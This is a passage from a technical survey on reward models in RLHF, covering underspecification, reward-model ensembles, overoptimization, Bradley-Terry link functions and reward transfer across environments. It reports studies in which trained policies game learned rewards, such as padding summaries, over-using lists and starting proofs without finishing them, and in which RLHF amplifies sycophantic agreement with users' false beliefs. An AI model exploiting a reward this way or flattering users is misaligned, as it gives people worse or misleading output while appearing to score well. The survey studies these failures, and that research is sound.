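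D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which doing well on the source requires learning something wrong for the target. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for that dataset had to use them. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the correct weights (1, 0) fit the source well, but nothing in training favors them over the alternatives. If source annotators rewarded length for its own sake and target users don't, that would be a structural conflict.

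One can distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification by training the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and testing every copy on data that differ from the source in a known way. A structural conflict should give all the copies the same defect. If the copies are equally accurate on the source but differ widely on the new test, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

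The problem persists in newer models. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training runs that reached similar capability differed in how often the model disclosed that it had failed, a behavior the reward didn't cover. Some runs used the same seed and data order and differed only in low-level details of the arithmetic, and this was enough to alter the behavior.

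### An experiment with 25 reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied this kind of test to reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they read. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news without factual errors. (For the news task the training labels recorded whether one text supported another, instead of which of two people preferred.)

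The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out source data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones (3 billion parameters) had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For dialogue, their mean accuracy was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had the models choose the best of several new summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same Reddit summary.

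| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some of this decline is harmless, since a longer list contains more summaries that are almost equally good, so the scores are better evidence. The summary that a model scored highest out of 64 beat the average summary by 2.21 points on that model's own scores, by 1.96 points on the scores of other models with the same pretraining seed, and by 1.68 points on the scores of models with different pretraining seeds. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the model that made the choice, and checking with models that had the same pretraining would have caught less than half of that. Larger models did no better, since the share was 20% for the smallest size and 24% for the largest.

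The large effect of the pretraining seed is consistent with the two-feature example, where the starting point determines whatever the comparisons don't. All five models from one pretrained copy start with the same internal features, and fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons is unlikely to change the features that those comparisons don't test.

Banerjee and colleagues later found disagreement even among reward models that differed only in their output layers. They trained ten output layers on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using about 50,000 comparisons. For a typical response, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 2. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied across layers, so the layers didn't differ merely by a constant. Because the features were frozen, training each layer was an ordinary logistic regression, and layers trained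 for long enough would agree wherever the comparisons gave good coverage. The disagreement must therefore come from directions in feature space that the comparisons covered weakly, from stopping training early, or from both.

### How far ensembles help

Averaging an ensemble, or group, of reward models should cancel some of their errors if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining seed with ensembles of five that didn't. Bradley-Terry scores can shift by any constant for each prompt, so the researchers made the models' scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

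In best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by single large reward models beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, according to an even larger T5 reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90.0% for one whose members had different pretraining. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the minimum or subtracting the standard deviation, were rarely better than the plain average.

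The differences were greater in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the average score the larger model assigned to dialogue policies trained on the smallest reward models. A lower penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Weight of the penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
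| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Every column rises and then falls. This pattern is called overoptimization, where training past some point still raises the reward model's score but makes the real results worse. Varied pretraining delayed and reduced the fall. With larger reward models, ensembles with different pretraining showed no fall over the range tested. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than evaluation with this judge.

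Ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the original dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and news summaries became shorter and omitted numbers. Averaging can't correct an error that every member shares, and the members' agreement makes the score look trustworthy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty reasonably well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the models extrapolate in the same direction.

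Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches, including one network with several output layers, small add-on modules, and averaging the weights of several models into one. These methods usually start from a single pretrained model, so they lose the kind of variety that helped most in 2023. Researchers still commonly treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, as *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does with three small Qwen models. It also reports that keeping a policy close to its starting point during offline training can make reward hacking worse in the online stage that follows.

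### How optimization magnifies errors

A best-of-n calculation shows why an error that hardly matters in a comparison of two answers can matter a great deal when a policy searches for the best one. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the top score among $n$ answers averages $m_n\sqrt{1+s^2}$. On average, a fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ of any score is true quality, so

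$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true quality of the chosen answer}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

For 16 answers, $m_n$ is about 1.77. If $s$ is 0.5, the top score averages 1.97, and the chosen answer's expected quality is 80% of that, or 1.58. If $s$ is 2, the top score averages 3.95, but the expected quality is only 20% of that, or 0.79. The less accurate model's choice therefore scores twice as high on average but is half as good. A reward model's $s$ can easily rise from 0.5 to 2 when its inputs change from well-covered pairs to poorly covered ones.

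With errors of this kind, though, true quality keeps rising with $n$, only more slowly than the score. A fall like the one in the dialogue experiment requires a different kind of error.

#### Rare but very large errors

Suppose instead that a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and adds an enormous error to the score of the remaining one. The size of this error varies widely and is unrelated to the answer's quality. Whenever the candidates include such an answer, the model will choose it. The table compares this model with the two above.

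| | Normal errors, $s=0.5$ | Normal errors, $s=2$ | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 85% | 65% | 99.9% |
| Quality, best of 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.74 |
| Quality, best of 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| Quality, best of 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| Quality, best of 10,000 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

The model with 99.9% accuracy is the best of the three for short searches but useless for long ones. Pairwise accuracy on a few thousand test pairs would barely reveal this problem, because it doesn't measure the size of errors.

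*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this for policies trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score while its true quality stays about where it began. Moving a tiny amount of probability onto responses with enormous errors raises the average score a great deal but adds little to the penalty, because the policy is otherwise unchanged. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true quality of the best policy under the penalty does improve, with no upper limit.

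Errors that are independent of quality can at worst reduce a best-of-n choice to average quality. Some of Eisenstein and colleagues' policies seem to have fallen below average. When they trained Reddit summarizers on the smallest single reward models, the larger judge's score rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as they relaxed the penalty, then dropped to −1.78. This suggests that the errors were related to quality, as they would be if a model kept rewarding extra length after it stopped being useful.

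### Measured overoptimization

Researchers knew of this problem before language models made it prominent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes simulated control tasks in which reward models did well on held-out comparisons but still produced poor policies. The learned reward was even higher for those policies than for policies trained on the true reward.

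Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point (the quantity the penalty measures), then declined. They found no simple rule for how this pattern depended on the number of comparisons.

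Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The reasoning resembles the best-of-n calculation. Aouad and colleagues make the severe assumption that the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed. This rules out generalization, because comparisons then carry no information about responses that aren't in them. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses. There are at most $2M$ of these, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

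The formula nevertheless fits their measurements well. They trained Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any search length. For the smallest model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $M$ explained 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact form. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

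Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%. The formula also implies that a policy trained on few comparisons should stay closer to its starting point. These experiments reranked or reweighted existing responses and used a model as the judge, so they don't show that the rule holds for policies in training or for human judgments.

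The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but by less each time. It also cites a result that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods. The columns with normal errors show that this can't be true for every kind of error.

Newer kinds of reward model have the same problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a process reward model trained on step labels led to reward hacking in every Qwen2.5 model tested, even when combined with a verifiable reward. A process reward model trained without step labels worked for the math versions of Qwen, but a general 7B model learned to exploit it by starting correct derivations and not finishing them.

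For creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs but usually produced worse policies. Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Judges saved partway through training sometimes produced better policies than the finished ones, so keeping the most accurate version may mean discarding one that produces a better policy.

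## How much depends on the formula that links value to choice?

People never compare most pairs of responses, so a reward model has to infer which response they would prefer. That inference depends partly on the link function, which turns score gaps into choice probabilities. The usual link functions give nearly the same results when preferences are mild, but when preferences are strong, their results can differ on which of two responses is better, and even on which of two classes of responses scores higher on average.

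### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one way to derive the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a fixed true score, and that each annotator perceives this score plus some error and picks the response with the higher perceived score. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with one longer tail), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the probit link, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.

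The Bradley-Terry model makes four assumptions:

- Each response has one score, which captures everything about it that affects people's choices. This fails if annotators want different things.
- Preferences are transitive: if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they usually prefer A to C. The model goes further, because the first two probabilities determine the third exactly.
- Other options have no effect on the odds between A and B. Suppose three replies are equally good but two are near copies. The model gives each a one-third chance of being the favorite, though people might well pick the distinctive one half the time. This matters when annotators rank several responses at once and developers split the ranking into pairs.
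- The noise is logistic and has the same spread for every pair.

People violate some of these assumptions. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that choices can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons.

### How the link fills in missing comparisons

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. Under the logistic link, a 90% preference means a score gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Gaps add, so A scores $2\ln 9 \approx 4.39$ higher than C, and people should prefer C to A with probability $1/(1+81)$, or 1.2%. Under the normal link, each gap is 1.28 and the total is 2.56, so people should prefer C to A 0.5% of the time. The table adds a link based on the Cauchy distribution, which allows for occasional very large errors.

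| Observed preference for A over B, and for B over C | Logistic: C beats A | Normal: C beats A | Cauchy: C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 0.010% | 0.0002% | 0.5% |

All three links fit the observed comparisons perfectly, so those comparisons can't show which link is right. Telling the links apart would require many comparisons of A with C. If 1,000 people compared the two, about 12 would choose C under the logistic link and 5 under the normal one. Sun, Shen and Ton note that in typical language-model data, annotators compare each response only once.

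Every link ranks A above C, but the choice of link can change how other responses rank. If people prefer another response, D, to C 99% of the time, the logistic and normal links order A and D differently. The logistic link predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, so it ranks D above A and predicts that D beats A 55% of the time. The normal link predicts that A beats C 99.5% of the time, so it ranks A above D and predicts that A beats D 59% of the time.

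### Strong preferences

Even with the right link, predictions for unseen pairs can be fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, start from the fact that gaps add. If $g$ is the link and $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B, then

$$p_{AC} = g\big(g^{-1}(p_{AB}) + g^{-1}(p_{BC})\big).$$

Differentiating shows how much the prediction for A and C moves when the observed preference between A and B changes slightly:

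$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{g'(s_A - s_C)}{g'(s_A - s_B)},$$

where $s$ is a response's score. A smooth link that rises from 0 to 1 has to flatten out at both ends, so the denominator approaches zero as $p_{AB}$ approaches 1. If A and C are about equally good, the numerator doesn't shrink with it, and the ratio grows without limit. For the logistic link, the ratio is $p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})/[p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})]$.

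In one example, B is a poor response that beats C only 2% of the time and loses to A 99% of the time. Under the logistic link, A's odds of beating C are its odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C, which are 1 to 49. If two training runs learn slightly different probabilities that A beats B, 0.9801 and 0.9999, then A's odds of beating B are about 49.25 to 1 in the first run and 9,999 to 1 in the second. Its odds of beating C are therefore about 1 to 1 in the first run and 204 to 1 in the second.

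| Learned probability that A beats B | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: A beats C | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Normal: A beats C | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

A difference of two percentage points on the training pair changes the prediction from even odds to near certainty. The problem is like ranking two chess grandmasters by how often each beats a beginner. The paper reports 0.96 for the logistic link at 0.9999, but its formula gives 0.995.

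Strong preferences are also hard to measure accurately. If A's true win rate against B is 99%, A has a 37% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons. If it does, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so the data alone don't determine a finite gap. Raheja and Pochhi describe one remedy, Identity Preference Optimization, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls every gap toward a fixed target.

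How often this matters depends on the data. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that, if the two observed probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and exceed 10 in about 0.3%. A dataset where most rejected responses are obviously bad would have many more sensitive pairs.

They also tested the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The training data fixed the preference for the first animal over the second at 99%, varied the preference for the second over the third, and never compared the first with the third. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. Fairly small changes in the data moved some learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some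 of these jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, and the researchers tentatively attributed this to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

### When no scores fit the choices

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model misses these preferences and predicts 50% for every pair. With a less symmetrical cycle, the model can make a worse error by scoring one response above another that people prefer to it.

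*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) constructs such a case. A user states a false belief, and a policy can give four responses, two that agree with the user and two that correct the user. The table shows how often people prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | Share of policy's output | Agree 1 | Agree 2 | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Best-fitting score |
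|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree 1 | 10% | – | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% | −0.27 |
| Agree 2 | 50% | 50.9% | – | 35.6% | 98.0% | 0.02 |
| Correct 1 | 30% | 58.6% | 64.4% | – | 5.6% | 0.15 |
| Correct 2 | 10% | 87.4% | 2.0% | 94.4% | – | −0.28 |

People prefer Agree 2 to Correct 2, Correct 2 to Correct 1, and Correct 1 to Agree 2, so no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias toward agreement as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, weighted by how often the policy produces each response. In this example the bias is +0.32. If the logistic model fitted, agreeing responses would score 0.32 higher on average than correcting ones, but in the best fit they score about 0.07 lower.

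The fitted scores agree with a simple count of wins, because agreeing responses win only 48% of the weighted comparisons with correcting ones. The scores rank the two kinds of response in the wrong order if judged by the log-odds, but the positive log-odds come entirely from one lopsided pair.

The ranking of the two correcting responses is harder to defend. Correct 1 gets the highest score of the four responses and Correct 2 the lowest, although people prefer Correct 2 to Correct 1 94% of the time. Correct 1 scores well because people usually prefer it to Agree 2, which makes up half of the policy's output. If the policy produced all four responses equally often, the same preferences would put Agree 2 first, Correct 2 a close second, Correct 1 third and Agree 1 last.

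This matters for transfer because, when no set of scores fits every choice, changing the mix of pairs people compare changes the learned scores, even if people judge each pair exactly as before. When some set does fit, enough data will lead to those scores whatever the mix.

### The argument that only order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that Bradley-Terry is a reasonable choice but not a necessary one. A developer who wants the best of several responses needs only their order, which any increasing transformation of the scores preserves. In their view, the predicted probabilities can therefore be wrong without doing any harm.

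A simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry is a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, without using the other response. The classifier's output serves as the score. The paper that proposes it compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Each trained model chose the best of 500 responses, and the larger model scored the choice. The classifiers did better overall, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In the tests that varied label quality, the simulated annotators made errors according to the logistic formula, which is the one Bradley-Terry assumes. Bradley-Terry still did worse when labels were noisy, so in this setting robustness to bad labels mattered more than using the correct formula.

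*Sign-SZPO* (2025) tests what happens when algorithms assume the wrong link. In its control tasks, simulated preferences followed a linear link, while most of the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Performance fell significantly for most of those algorithms. The paper's own method, which uses only the sign of the estimated preference (which option people favor, not by how much), performed about as well as before and ranked first.

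*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so the model can represent divided opinion about a response. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the two started from different language models, so the formula may not explain the gap. On two of the four benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry model beat the new method's basic version at every size tested.

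The order-only argument also depends on training having found the right order. In the example with A, C and D, the logistic and normal links fitted the same comparisons but ranked A and D differently.

### When order is not enough

The result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With three equally likely responses and $\beta = 1$, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 have the same order but lead to 7%, 44% and 49%.

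*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows which changes to the scores can affect such a policy. Once the developer has fixed how far the policy may move on average, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt or multiplying every score by the same positive number makes no difference, but other changes can matter. Kallus also shows that comparisons can determine the scores up to these two changes without an assumed link, provided that people compare all three pairs within sufficiently varied sets of three responses. In each set, the two smaller score gaps must add up to the largest, so any distortion $m$ of the gaps must satisfy $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$, and the only increasing functions that do so are rescalings. In the 90% example, the missing comparison of A with C would reveal the link. Kallus develops methods that learn a policy without specifying the link, and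 demonstrates them on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 model.

#### Averages

Averages also depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimization, a policy agrees with a user's false belief more often if agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections. They also show that agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have the lower average, because a few of them score far below the corrections. The numbers below are a mild version of their construction, with all corrections scored at 0.

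| Agreeing responses | Share | Beat a correction | Logistic score | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Unusual | 10% | 2% | −3.89 | −2.05 |
| Average | | 54% | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Both links put the three kinds of response in the same order and fit these win rates exactly. But weak optimization would make the policy less sycophantic under the logistic link and more sycophantic under the normal link. Comparing typical with unusual agreeing responses would hardly help determine which link is right, because the typical ones would win 98.7% of the time under the logistic link and 98.9% under the normal link.

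The same problem arises with risky choices. Suppose a bad outcome scores 0, a middling one 1 and an excellent one 3. A gamble with an even chance of bad or excellent averages 1.5, which is better than a certain middling outcome. If excellent scores 1.5 instead, the three outcomes keep their order, but the gamble averages 0.75 and is worse than the middling outcome. The problem also arises when an agent adds up rewards over many steps, or when a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score.

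#### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that rankings of answers alone can't determine how to make trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one model answers a medical question better and another writes a better poem. Two developers agree on both judgments but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data will choose the same model for both developers, and one will get the model that does worse on the prompt they care about more. Such trade-offs occur in practice. In a DPO run that the researchers tracked, 27 of 100 validation examples had a higher loss than at the start.

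Bradley-Terry scores estimate the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, but consistency reflects how easy a difference is to see as well as how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would give the two improvements similar score gaps.

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay for the better response, which took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the two. They collected more than 25,000 valuations from five annotators. The amounts were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. That evidence is indirect because the distribution pools many different pairs, while Bradley-Terry makes an assumption about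 how people's judgments of a single pair vary.

The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version trained to match the amounts people would pay. In a small test, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. The new version favored the model the annotators preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. When fully trained on the human data, the two versions produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighted by what people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, the new version did worse, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%.

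## Does a reward learned in one environment stay right in another?

Researchers describe tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot or playing a game, in terms of states, actions, dynamics and discounting. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. The value of a state is the expected total discounted reward from following the best policy from that state on.

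Researchers have long hoped that rewards would transfer to new dynamics better than policies do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work in 2000. For example, a driver's policy is a series of turns, which is no use when a road on the route closes. The driver's reward, such as arriving quickly without a crash, still applies, and a planner can use it to find another route.

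A learned reward stays right in a new environment only if it describes the goal and not the way to reach it. But many different rewards can explain the same behavior in the original environment, and some of them favor different behavior in others. People may also choose an option because of what it leads to, while the reward model treats their choice as evidence that the option is good in itself.

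Most of the theory about different rewards that explain the same behavior concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the task. Demonstrations and comparisons carry different information, so results about one may not apply to the other.

### Rewards that agree in the source

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to change a reward without changing which policies are best in the source. One is potential shaping. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

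$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives extra reward for entering a state with high potential and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

The added rewards cancel only at the discount rate used in the formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that can go directly to its destination or stop once on the way. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. Assigning the stop a potential of 20 changes the detour's rewards to 18 and −18.

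| Discount rate | Direct route | Detour, original reward | Detour, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 + 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 | 18 − 0.90 × 18 = 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | 18 − 0.95 × 18 = 0.9 |

At 0.90, the two rewards favor the detour equally. At 0.95, the original reward still favors the detour, but the shaped one favors the direct route.

The other change is redistribution over next states, which alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other three directions work the same way. Here are two rewards that fit the example.

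| Actual move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so demonstrators would behave the same way under either reward. On a dry floor, where every move goes in the intended direction, an agent maximizing reward A goes right and one maximizing reward B goes left.

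Potential shaping doesn't change the optimal policy under new dynamics if the reward depends on the state the agent reaches. But if the reward function takes only the current state and action as input, the shaping term has to use the average potential of the next state, which depends on the training environment's dynamics. For example, if a robot's reward for leaning reflects the progress that leaning brings on a dry floor, the robot will get the same reward for leaning on ice, even if it makes less progress there.

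#### What no algorithm can guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that if the source and target dynamics differ in even one state, no algorithm can guarantee that the learned and true rewards have the same best policies in the target. This holds under each of the three usual assumptions about demonstrators: that they always act optimally, that they choose better actions more often, or that they maximize reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The same is true if the discount rate changes, unless actions don't affect what happens next. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the proofs already assume that the algorithm knows the demonstrator's policy exactly.

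In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a learned reward would be nearly right if the source and target were nearly the same. Their 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed. Whatever the demonstrator does, the rewards that fit its behavior include some that are as far apart in the target as the paper's distance measure allows. That measure reflects how badly an agent could do by optimizing one reward instead of the other. The discounting example shows why similarity isn't enough. Shaping distorts the detour's value by the potential times the difference between the discount rates, so a large enough potential can reverse a choice even when the rates are nearly equal.

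These theorems describe worst cases. They show that bad rewards can fit the data, not that an algorithm would choose one, and they allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate point out that the problem can disappear for a narrower class of reward functions. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best. Changing where episodes begin is also harmless, because the same policies stay optimal.

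Comparisons can sometimes distinguish rewards that demonstrations can't. Suppose people compare two clips from the slippery grid, one of a straight move right and one of a diagonal move right, and judge each by the reward it contains. With a logistic link, they would choose the straight move 50% of the time under reward A and 5% of the time under reward B, so their comparisons would quickly distinguish the two. But people might instead judge the decision to go right, which is the same in both clips. They would then be indifferent under either reward, and their comparisons would be no more informative than demonstrations. Whether the impossibility results extend to comparisons therefore depends on how people judge the clips.

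### Judging an option by where it leads

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

The same mistake can prevent a reward from transferring. In a game, for example, an agent might have time to fetch a coin or a key, but not both. The coin is worth 1. The key is worth nothing, but it opens a chest worth 3. People compare a clip that ends as the agent picks up the key with a clip that ends as it picks up the coin. If they count what will happen next, the key clip is worth 3 and the coin clip 1, so they choose the key clip 88% of the time. A standard reward model is fitted as if they had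 counted only what happened during the clips, so it scores picking up a key 2 points above picking up a coin.

This error does no harm in training, where fetching the key is the right choice. In a new version of the game with keys but no chests, the agent still fetches the key and earns nothing, when it could have taken the coin. More comparisons from the original game would only reinforce the high value the model assigns to keys.

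Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons. They assume that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of its final state, and that their choices follow a logistic link. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons overlap enough to connect all the states, the standard method learns each state's value (plus a constant) instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

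#### Failure without a change of environment

Treating value as reward can also ruin a policy in the source environment. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent rarely leaves the waiting state, must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, and returns to the waiting state afterwards. It can also stay on the stepping stone.

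Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the waiting state. The best policy always keeps moving and earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the stepping stone is 1 instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, slightly more than moving on. The agent therefore stays and loses 1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment. A learned reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value is enough to cause this, because the stepping stone's value is almost as high as the goal's.

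The failure depends on an environment where the agent can't return to the goal often but can occupy the stepping stone without limit. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, which completes the level and ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward went to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that repeatedly gets a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute but never moves on to the longer periods that would cure the patient.

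Their proof that a slight mixture is enough covers only the three-state environment. They also acknowledge that a learned reward in a real task is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

### Do people compare accumulated reward or regret?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested how people judge clips of behavior. The standard assumption is that they compare accumulated reward, the sum of the rewards within each clip. The alternative is that they compare regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have certain outcomes,

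$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big],$$

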